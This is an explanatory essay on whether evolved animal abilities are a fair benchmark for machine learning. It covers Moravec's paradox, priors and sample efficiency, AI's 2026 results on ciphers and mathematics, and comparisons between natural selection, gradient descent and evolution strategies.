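# Biological evolution and machine learning: when evolved capacities are a fair benchmark for artificial systems

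## What is compared when evolution is set beside machine learning?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often measure their systems against animals. Animals see, move and find food after little practice, using bodies and brains that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. In machine learning, the branch of AI behind most current systems, a machine learns a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Whether animals' skills can help us judge how well machines learn depends on what we compare and why.

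A newborn plains zebra can stand within 12 minutes of birth, walk well at 35 minutes, and run within an hour, according to Roger Williams Park Zoo's *Plains Zebra*. San Diego Zoo's *African Plains* gives similar times and a reason: the mare has to move with the herd to find food and water, and she cannot leave the foal behind.

By contrast, the four-legged robot in *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) learned to walk on real ground, starting with a minute in which its controller picked joint positions at random. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily. After ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and within about 20 minutes it walked. In *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), a smaller four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour with each of two learning methods, one of which began with about four minutes of random movement.

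The foal on its own shows very little about the robot's learning method. Compared directly, the times even favour the robot, though the foal runs after its mother across open country and the robot has only just managed a walk. The comparison misleads because the foal's hour is not the whole of its preparation. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, used the zebra to make this point in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked why an AI system should not make sense of the world from scratch, as an animal seems to. Karpathy replied that the foal's running is "something that's baked in" rather than learned by trial and error after birth, and that animals come from a process of optimisation that AI companies do not run.

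### Evolution, development and learning in animals

Natural selection works on differences between individuals. Some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, and if offspring inherit them, the more successful variants become more common with each generation. Individuals don't have to learn anything for this to happen. If zebra foals that are slow to stand die more often, later foals will tend to descend from those that stood quickly.

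Parents mainly pass on the genome, the complete set of an organism's DNA. DNA is a long chain made of four kinds of chemical unit, and the human genome has about three billion of these units. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that in animals with large brains, the genome encodes rules by which the brain wires itself up rather than listing each connection between nerve cells.

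Development is the process by which a fertilised egg, following those rules, grows into a working body. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) describes how brain development involves much the same events in much the same order across mammals, but birth comes at different points in the sequence. Sheep are born late in the sequence and are precocial, meaning able to move about soon after birth, whereas rats and mice are born early and helpless. The zebra has therefore been developing since long before the zoo starts timing it. The review *Regulation of Joint Tissues and Joint Function* puts zebra gestation at 11 to 13 months, and *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* reports that the timing of a mammal's first steps corresponds to the maturity of its brain, not its date of birth.

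Lifetime learning, finally, is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour that results from its own experience. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are, because no genome could encode their locations.

An evolved capacity here means an ability that natural selection has shaped over many generations. It need not be innate (present or developing without being learned from experience). Human speech is an evolved capacity, yet children have to learn every word of their language. Even a foal probably practises a little. Cyber Valley's *Robot dog learns to walk in one hour* describes newborn animals as relying at first on hard-wired reflexes in the spinal cord that help keep them from falling while they learn to coordinate their muscles and tendons more precisely.

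### How a neural network acquires a skill

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection multiplies the number passing through it by a strength, and these strengths, with a few other settings, are the network's parameters. Zador counts *N* + *N*² parameters in a network of *N* units where each unit connects to every unit and has one setting of its own, so a network of a thousand units has about a million parameters. People often compare parameters with synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

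Gradient descent is the usual way to find good values for a neural network's parameters. The training program measures the error in the network's output, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce it, and moves each parameter a small step in that direction. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single parameter *w*, and should return 6 for the input 2. With *w* = 1 it returns 2, so the squared error is 16. One step might raise *w* to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the squared error down to 5.76. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of parameters at once.

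Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on broad data, before developers adapt a model to particular tasks. A language model, for instance, is trained to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Karpathy distinguishes two results of pretraining, a great deal of knowledge and general procedures for handling new material.

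In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Smith and colleagues gave their robot full reward when its forward speed was within a target range and less when it was outside that range. They deducted a small amount for turning and did not show the robot how to place its feet.

In-context learning is a trained model's adaptation to examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 7, and then the number 4 alone, a language model can continue with 9. It infers the rule from the examples, and the network retains nothing from them once they are gone from its input. How this works inside the network is still partly unknown. Karpathy thinks the layers may run something like a small gradient descent of their own.

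Zador attributes confusion over the word "learning" to its different technical meanings in machine learning and biology. In machine learning, it covers the whole process of encoding regularities from data in a network's parameters, starting from random connections. Biologists use it only for what an animal acquires from experience during its lifetime, not for wiring that the genome specifies on its own. Training a network from scratch therefore has to do what evolution and individual learning do together in animals. Zador remarks that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for training a network on labelled examples as "supervised learning".

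He describes the animal case as two nested loops: an outer loop in which evolution changes the genome from generation to generation, and an inner loop in which each animal learns during its own life. AI has no such obvious division, and writers draw the line in different places. Steven Byrnes's essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares natural selection with the algorithm that edits a network during training. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" because it provides a starting point for further learning. Patel objects that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

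### Priors and sample efficiency

Two terms help describe the foal's advantage over the robot. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing the task's data, whether inherited or learned earlier. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

Two hypothetical learners watch someone put a ball under one of two cups and must predict where it is. The first starts with 99 to 1 odds in favour of persistence, the theory that a hidden ball stays where it was put, while the second gives the same odds that it is equally likely to be under either cup. Each time the experimenter lifts the cups, the ball is where it was put. This outcome is certain under persistence and has a probability of one half under the other theory, so by Bayes' rule each trial doubles the odds in favour of persistence. The second learner starts with those odds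 at 1 to 99, so it needs 7 trials to consider persistence more likely and 14 to become at least as confident as the first learner was at the start.

The first learner is far more sample-efficient, but both learners revise their beliefs by exactly the same rule. They differ only in their priors. The number of trials does not show whether the first learner inherited its prior or acquired it by playing with balls and cups for a year.

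Robots have priors as well, mostly from their designers. Smith and colleagues allowed each joint to move only within a limited range around a standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this restriction, so its 20 minutes of learning were not quite "from scratch". Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, measured the value of another piece of built-in knowledge, that a humanoid's left and right sides mirror each other. When they trained simulated humanoid robots to walk, a step with the left leg also served, in mirror image, as a lesson for the right. One of the two robot models learned to walk after 13 minutes' worth of practice with this addition and 21 without it. The other took 13 and 18 minutes. These are averages over only two runs each, but both models learned faster with the addition, and the rest of the learning method was unchanged.

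The amount of practice can also differ from the elapsed training time. Bohlinger and Peters counted the experience of a single robot. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid controllers on one graphics processor, with thousands of simulated robots practising in parallel. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier project in which 20 minutes of training contained 80 hours of simulated experience. A report that a robot learned to walk in minutes can refer to either elapsed time or experience, and only the amount of experience is relevant to sample efficiency.

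### Five uses of an evolved capacity

People cite animals' abilities in arguments about AI for roughly five kinds of purposes, and a single article may combine several of them.

The most modest comparison uses animals to prove that something is possible. If an animal can do something, then some physical system can do it, and any general argument that it is impossible is wrong. Most research on reinforcement learning takes place in simulation, and Lupu and colleagues cite experiments on animal learning as ample evidence that a learner can also acquire behaviour directly from physical experience.

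An evolved capacity can also set a level of performance to reach. Zador proposed in 2019 that AI researchers aim for the intelligence of a mouse before that of a human, partly because he thought the step from mouse to human might be much smaller than the step from current AI to a mouse. How the mouse acquired its abilities and how many examples a machine would need to match them are separate questions.

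Other writers use animals as a measure of how efficiently a system should learn. Zador mentions a network that answers questions about pictures and was trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every second for about a year to receive as many labelled examples. Because children learn to recognise objects without doing this, many researchers have inferred that they must have a better learning algorithm, which AI ought to look for. Zador concludes instead that much of what the child needs is present at birth.

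The age of an evolved ability may also indicate how much effort an engineer should expect to spend reproducing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988, in a passage that Zador quotes, that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning is not intrinsically very difficult and only seems so to us.

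Lastly, an animal can be a template for design. Convolutional networks, which long dominated computer vision, apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, an idea their inventors took partly from the structure of animals' visual systems. Circuits in the spinal cord generate the basic rhythm of an animal's steps, and in *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) built an artificial rhythm generator of this kind into the controller of a four-legged robot. In simulation, the robot never fell while learning. When they trained it for speed, however, it reached only about half the pace of a version that controlled its joints directly.

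The same comparison between an animal and a machine can be fair for one of these uses and unfair for another. If someone mentions the zebra foal only to show that a body on four thin legs can run over rough ground, it does not matter whether the foal learned to run, inherited the skill or did some of both. But if they then claim that a robot which needs more than an hour must have a poor learning algorithm, the fairness of the comparison depends mainly on how much of the skill the foal learned in its first hour.

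## Are evolutionarily old skills harder for machines?

By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good draughts. In the early 1970s, research groups at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave their machines cameras and mechanical arms so that these reasoning programs could work with real objects. The best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely, as Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991). The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that Moravec worked on, needed about five hours to cross a large room. Its computer calculated for about 15 minutes before each metre, according to his *Robots That Rove* (1984).

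Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines mastered some tasks that people find hard before they mastered perception and movement, which people find easy. The name comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which also gave an evolutionary explanation. If the explanation is right, the age of an evolved capacity can help engineers predict how hard it will be to reproduce.

### Moravec's argument and Brooks's timeline

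Moravec argues that natural selection organised large parts of the brain to see and move efficiently, because for hundreds of millions of years animals that did either badly were more likely to die. Abstract reasoning is so recent that selection has had little time to improve it, and the brain does it inefficiently. A chess program therefore has a lower human standard to match than a machine that sees. He thinks we misjudge how hard these tasks are partly because nearly everyone sees and walks well, so these skills seem ordinary. Before computers, we also couldn't tell how badly we reason, because we had nothing to compare ourselves with.

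Moravec mostly uses "difficulty" to mean the amount of computation a task needs. He illustrates this with addition. In 1984 an average computer could add a million large numbers in a second, over a million times faster than a person. Yet he estimated that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could add a thousand numbers per second. A whole brain rewired this way would be 100,000 times faster than the computer. People are slow at sums because their neurons are arranged for other work, and in his view the neurons used for seeing are already arranged about as well for that task as the rewired neurons would be for adding.

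He was less consistent about how new reasoning is. In 1984 he called deep thinking a "parlor trick" developed over a few thousand years, but by 1988 he put its age at under 100,000 years. Both figures are far shorter than the billion years he allowed for the senses and muscles, so the argument doesn't depend on which is correct.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inferred how hard skills are from how long evolution took to produce them. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he noted that single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates only about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form go back 2.5 million years on his timeline, and writing less than 5,000. Because evolution took most of that time to produce creatures that can sense their surroundings and move about in them, he concluded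 that these abilities must be the hard part and that, once they are in place, language, reasoning and expert knowledge should be fairly simple. He therefore advised researchers to build simple but complete robots first and add abilities gradually.

Brooks treats the time a skill took to evolve as a measure of its difficulty, but a skill can also appear late because nothing favoured it earlier. People had brains capable of writing long before anyone wrote, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard writing is to learn. In his reply to Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but he thought a creature without concepts could go only so far. If he is right, the step from an insect-like robot to a reasoning one might be large, even though the corresponding step in evolution was quick.

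### Selection pressure as well as age

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) accepts much of Moravec's explanation but thinks a skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication, for example, is very old in animals, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people can.

Erdil therefore sets two conditions. The skill must be old, because natural selection is slow. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to predominate among bacteria in a laboratory. Being better at the skill must also have greatly improved an animal's chances of survival or reproduction throughout that time. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication, he argues, meets only the first, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest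 of its species does it badly. General reasoning is too recent to meet the first condition.

The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it compares rates of transmission. Two computers exchange data quickly because engineers have given them a shared code. Much of the difficulty in human conversation is working out what the other person means, which a fast connection doesn't help with. But Erdil's second condition is reasonable even without this example, because selection will not have improved a skill that has existed for 500 million years without affecting how many offspring an animal leaves.

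Nobody can measure past selection on most skills directly, so Erdil proposes using how much people differ in a skill as a proxy. Strong selection removes the genetic variants that do badly, until almost everyone performs at a similar level. He wouldn't expect genes to make some people's metabolism ten times as energy-efficient as other people's, but he thinks they could well make some people ten times as productive in mathematical research. A small gap between the median person and the best people, after equal training, would then suggest that evolution has heavily optimised the skill and that it will be hard for machines. Such small gaps would also explain why the paradox surprises people, since they tend to call a task easy when nobody is much better at it than they are.

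But people also perform alike at easy tasks. Almost every adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the gap between the median and the best player is zero. Yet natural selection has never favoured good players, and a beginner can program a computer to play the game. The proxy is useful only where it is possible to do much better than most people do. Erdil treats it as one signal among many.

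From these ideas, Erdil predicted that AI would relatively early automate the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music, and large parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because it depends on perception and dexterity. Working in person was not the deciding factor, since teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but don't need unusual physical skill. He also expected earlier automation where an AI system could train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime, and he named the shortage of good data as the main obstacle in research.

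### Which tasks count as evidence?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then checking whether the two are related. AI researchers have instead drawn their examples from problems they find interesting, which leaves out most of the tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

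| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; identifying hit songs; reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

The examples are Narayanan's. Programmers solve thousands of problems like those in the top left cell every day without anyone remarking on it. Problems in the bottom right cell attract little serious work because there is almost no progress to report. He also puts in this cell the thousands of "NP-complete" problems, for which mathematicians have strong reasons to think that no efficient general solution exists. Researchers mostly discuss problems in the other two cells, such as football, which is a good test of progress because people show that it can be done, and web search, which is worth a great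 deal of money.

This selection alone could produce a strong correlation. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell, so that the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is 0. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only five from each of the other two cells, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is about −0.9.

This is a serious problem for the popular version of the paradox, which holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. It is less of a problem for Erdil, who claims only that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are weakly correlated at best. His explanation concerns skills that selection has improved, and noughts and crosses is not one of them. But he too supports his account with chosen examples, and no one has yet scored a broad sample of tasks for age, past selection and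 difficulty.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec had praised STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 that worked out sequences of actions for a robot, but Narayanan points out that such programs succeed only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which Moravec's followers usually count as hard for machines. Moravec knew of this problem, and remarked in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without first having the older abilities.

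### Vision, language and proofs

Computer vision used to be a standard illustration of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, suddenly improved the recognition of objects in photographs. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, and Narayanan attributes much of the delay to the lack of graphics processors, chips that can do the necessary arithmetic quickly. In 1991 Moravec had listed neural networks among the "fads" that produced simple demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, so the paradox is a poor reason to expect physical work to stay hard to automate.

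The breakthrough is compatible with Moravec's account of why vision was hard. He thought that machines lacked computing power, and he expected hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. The breakthrough is harder to reconcile with the idea that machines master evolutionarily newer skills first. Machines became good at recognising objects about a decade before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, although sight is hundreds of millions of years older than language. Naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of what animals do with their eyes, but anyone defending the idea on those grounds would have to specify beforehand which parts of seeing are old and difficult.

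Progress in language and robotics fits the predicted order better. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before any robot could do general housework, which Erdil finds unsurprising because language evolved so recently. Brooks's ranking also fits, but his advice about what to build first does not, since companies built the chatbots without starting from a machine that could look after itself in the physical world.

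The evolutionary account has had its most striking success in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. Moravec predicted in 1991 that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, and Erdil listed the abstract parts of mathematics among his early candidates two years before the proof.

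The proof's implications for Narayanan's view are less simple. He considered AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research "still very much unsolved", but he could class mathematics with chess because its rules are unusually exact. His suggestion that reasoning depends on older skills, however, can be read in two ways. If it means that a system has to see and move for itself before it can reason well, Claude is a counterexample, at least in mathematics. If it means that reasoning needs a large stock of ordinary knowledge, the proof doesn't contradict it. Language models, unlike STRIPS, learn from text written by people who do see and move, and may have acquired some of that knowledge from it.

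### Why AI solved ciphers before scripts

Narayanan's table lists undeciphered scripts as hard for both people and machines. In autumn 2026, people using AI solved dozens of historical ciphers, which look like similar puzzles. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026).

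Some of these ciphers had gone unread mainly because historians had more important things to do, not because they were difficult. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The letter had been unread in an online archive, and the work might have taken weeks without digital tools.

Others were on published lists of unsolved problems. One was a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how the model solved it. A user asked only whether it could break any of the messages on a website. The model chose one that seemed related to a message whose text was already known, and guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row. It then wrote a simulator of the machine and a program to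 search for settings that would produce the name, and found the key. GPT-6 Astra also solved a German radio message from the First World War, as prinz (2026) describes in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*. The message used a known cipher that replaces each letter with a pair of letters from a grid, and a list of known keys existed.

In both cases the language was German, the method was known and only the key was missing. A wrong key nearly always produces nonsense, so the solver can recognise the right one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how much coded text is needed before only one sensible reading remains:

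required length ≈ uncertainty about the key ÷ redundancy of the language per letter

A cipher that swaps each letter of the English alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, an uncertainty of about 88 bits. English has roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, because some letters and combinations are much more common than others. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters, so a message of two or three lines normally has just one solution.

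An undeciphered script offers much less evidence to check a reading against. Scholars have not deciphered the signs on the seals of the Indus civilisation, which flourished over 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) gives three reasons: a typical inscription has about five signs, there is no translation into a known language, and nobody knows which language the people spoke. Some researchers doubt that the signs record language at all. Shannon's formula helps little when the redundancy of the language is unknown.

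In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. They assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. Claude matched the signs to words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and judged that the Tamil names fitted best. As a control, they repeated the test with the signs scrambled. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran the same code with Japanese and got a "reading" of one of the same seals. National Geographic reports substantial criticism from others too. If Garlapati's test is sound, the method can produce a fit for a language that is almost certainly wrong, so the fit with Tamil is poor evidence that the inscriptions are in Tamil.

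Even knowing many of a script's sounds may not be enough to understand its language. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, shares 60 syllable signs with Linear B, which scholars have been able to read since 1952, so they can guess how to pronounce much of it but don't know what the words mean. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reports that Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer, claimed in June 2026 to have identified the language as a relative of Hebrew, and that specialists were reviewing his work.

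Narayanan's example has therefore held up so far, while a related group of puzzles has become easy for machines within months. Evolutionary age cannot explain the difference, because ciphers and scripts both depend on writing, which is too recent for natural selection to have adapted people to either task.

### Data, checking and computing power

The amount of available data and the ease of checking answers explain AI's results on ciphers better than evolutionary age does. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because AI has less relevant material to work with. Narayanan suggests that AI may be limited in fields such as law because answers can't be checked quickly and accurately. Unlike a chess program, which can play millions of games and get the result of each, a system that writes legal arguments has no way to learn immediately which ones are good.

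Mathematics has both an enormous literature and proofs that computers can check. AI has made direct use of the literature. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify, and it passed six checking programs although no person had read it. People still need to judge whether the software was given the right statement to verify. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files released by OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Even so, few intellectual tasks have a test that is so strict and easy to run. Erdil's account predicts AI's success in mathematics,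 but the data and the checkers are enough to predict it without considering evolution.

Another rival explanation is computing power, which Moravec himself proposed before he wrote about the paradox. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations per second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, a large research computer of the time, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Part of this shortfall comes from the size of the input rather than from evolution. An image has a million points, compared with 64 squares on a chessboard, so seeing would need more arithmetic than chess even if both skills were equally old.

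More computing power does not guarantee success. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expressed doubt that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even on machines a billion times more powerful. In an exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson made the related point that where knowledge limits a field, there is no particular reason to expect AI's abilities to keep pace with computer speed. The history of machine vision supports both sides. Better hardware made the progress of 2012 possible, but it ran methods that researchers had developed largely in the 1980s, after the note was written.

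Old skills can also become much easier for machines when a lot of practice takes little time. Seo and colleagues trained humanoid controllers to walk, a very old kind of skill, in 15 minutes because thousands of simulated robots could practise at once and software could score every step. Robots in 2026 are still much less reliable at varied work with their hands, where the contact between fingers and objects is harder to simulate.

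Evolutionary age may nevertheless matter indirectly, by affecting what training data is available. People teach recent skills such as algebra and programming, so they have had to put them into words and symbols, and machines can learn from the resulting books and code. (Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has stressed that people need remarkably few examples even of these new skills.) Nobody has had to write instructions for keeping one's balance or closing a hand around an egg, because children develop these abilities without them. A company that wants to train a robot to handle eggs has to record or simulate the movements itself.

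## Does natural selection work like the training of a neural network?

In pretraining, a language model is trained on trillions of words, far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. If pretraining corresponds to a child's learning, the model learns very slowly. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, we should compare the child with the trained model, which can often learn a task from a few examples in its input. Researchers disagree about which comparison is right, and some reject both.

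### Four ways to match the processes

Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" because he sees imitating internet documents as the practical substitute for running evolution itself. He told Patel about an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from nothing presses keys and clicks more or less at random, so it hardly ever earns a reward to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of pretrained language models, with much better results.

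Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more tentative in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and said he didn't know the full answer. A human brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model's parameters begin as random numbers. Amodei therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning. He places in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning.

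In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman likens all training by gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. Gradient descent needs a large dataset to add a skill, and adding one can suddenly ruin another. People can learn from an explanation or a few examples, and their skills fade slowly. A trained model can also learn from an explanation or a few examples given in its input, and like a brain, it does so quickly on modest hardware.

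In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to training. Engineers then take the place of evolution. He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves, because automated search suits things that run quickly and are too complicated to design by hand. An image classifier is one example, since a computer can test it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer for a single run, and it works by a few simple principles that people can understand.

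### What each process changes and keeps

Natural selection and gradient descent both work through many small changes, and which changes they make depends on the changes' immediate effects. The table compares them with the two faster kinds of learning.

| | What changes | What guides the change | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural selection** | How common each gene variant is in a population | The number of offspring each individual leaves | The genome |
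| **Lifetime learning** | Connections in one brain | Errors, rewards and other experience | Skills and memories, until death |
| **Gradient descent** | All of a network's parameters | The effect of each parameter on the error | The parameters |
| **In-context learning** | Activity inside the network | The input, processed with fixed parameters | Nothing once the input is gone |

For a network with a million parameters, gradient descent uses a single example to calculate a separate adjustment to each parameter, while natural selection gets only one measure from a whole life, the number of offspring. If a foal has one mutation that improves its balance and another that weakens its sight, and a lion kills it, both mutations are lost with the foal, and its death doesn't show which one was responsible. Selection can separate the effects of such mutations only over many lives, as breeding puts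 them into different combinations.

The processes also differ in what happens to learning between steps. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) describes a generation of animals that is born, learns through billions of small changes in its brains, and dies. Their learning is lost, and all that remains is a slight shift in which genes are common. Pope assumes two brain updates per second over a 20-year human generation, or about 1.2 billion updates per brain for each step of selection. A network in training loses nothing comparable, because each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters left by the previous one.

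People avoid part of this loss by teaching one another. Pope calculates that if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived in culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain update probably achieves more, but nobody has measured either. He uses this to argue against the prediction that AI will make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did. He thinks the human leap came when culture let people pass on learning that had previously been lost at death, and that AI training has no waste on that scale left to remove.

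AI development does discard some learning. Pope acknowledges that companies train each new model from scratch, reusing the code and data but not the old parameters. In-context learning is also lost, and here pretraining has something like evolution's two loops. The model adapts to each document and then loses that adaptation, while gradient descent slightly changes its parameters. Since what the model picks up from the beginning of a document can help it predict the end, gradient descent strengthens whatever in the network makes good use of earlier text. Each document is a little like a very short life, in which the model processes thousands of words where a brain would go through a billion updates.

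### Estimating a gradient from random changes

Evolution strategies are methods that train a network by mutating it and scoring the results, without calculating a gradient directly. In the original version, from 1965, a program compared one parent with one mutated offspring and kept the better one. Modern versions make many copies of a network, add different random numbers to the parameters of each, and score them all. They then adjust the original network's parameters in the direction of the changes that went with high scores.

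Let θ be the list of *n* parameters, *F*(θ) the network's score, and ε a list of *n* independent random numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (from the bell-shaped normal distribution). The number σ sets the size of the mutation. Then

gradient of *F* ≈ average of *F*(θ + σε) ε / σ

To see why, suppose *F* is nearly a straight slope over the distance a mutation covers. If *g* is the gradient, the mutated network's score is about *F*(θ) + σ(*g*·ε), where *g*·ε means *g*₁ε₁ + *g*₂ε₂ + … + *g*ₙεₙ. Multiplying by ε/σ gives two terms, *F*(θ)ε/σ and (*g*·ε)ε. The first averages to zero because each random number is as likely to be negative as positive. The first parameter's entry in the second term is *g*₁ε₁² plus products of different random numbers. Those products average to zero and ε₁² averages to 1, so the entry averages to *g*₁. The same holds for every other parameter.

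That is the result for an unlimited number of copies. With *N* copies, the random parts don't fully cancel. Programs usually subtract the average score first, which removes most of the noise from the *F*(θ) term. The estimate then has about the right length in the direction of the gradient, plus an error at right angles to it that is √((*n* − 1)/*N*) times as long. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it comes to

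cosine ≈ √(*N* / (*N* + *n*))

With 1,000 copies of a network that has 1,000,000 parameters, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is √(1,000/1,001,000), or about 0.03, which puts them about 88 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.9 would take more than four million copies. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, finds all million values with roughly as much computation as running the network three times.

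### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Evolution strategies average over a population, but even a single mutating network can approximate gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a program that mutates every parameter slightly and keeps the change only if the error does not rise. A second version sometimes also keeps a change that raises the error, with a probability that falls as the increase grows. The paper proves that as the mutations become very small, both versions turn into gradient descent with added random noise, which averages out over many independent runs.

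They tested this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent. For one with 7,489 parameters, averaging separate runs produced essentially the same network as gradient descent. With larger mutations, networks could still learn but no longer matched gradient descent.

Each run is inefficient in a way that the average doesn't show. Under the stricter rule, Whitelam and colleagues' formulas give an average useful movement of σ/√(2π) per step and a random movement of about σ√(*n*/2). In the larger network, the random part is therefore about 150 times as long as the useful part. Life on Earth is a single run, so a theorem about averages is weak evidence about the path that any one lineage took.

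Buckman notes that evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit "with a handful of assumptions", one of which is that every parameter varies equally. Whitelam and colleagues also consider mutations of unequal size, and find that parameters that mutate more also move more. Natural selection likewise can't improve a trait that doesn't vary, however useful the improvement would be. Their result doesn't extend to populations whose members exchange information, or to mutations that alter a network's structure. Sexual reproduction and changes to the body plan are the biological counterparts of these two cases.

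### What selection cannot learn efficiently

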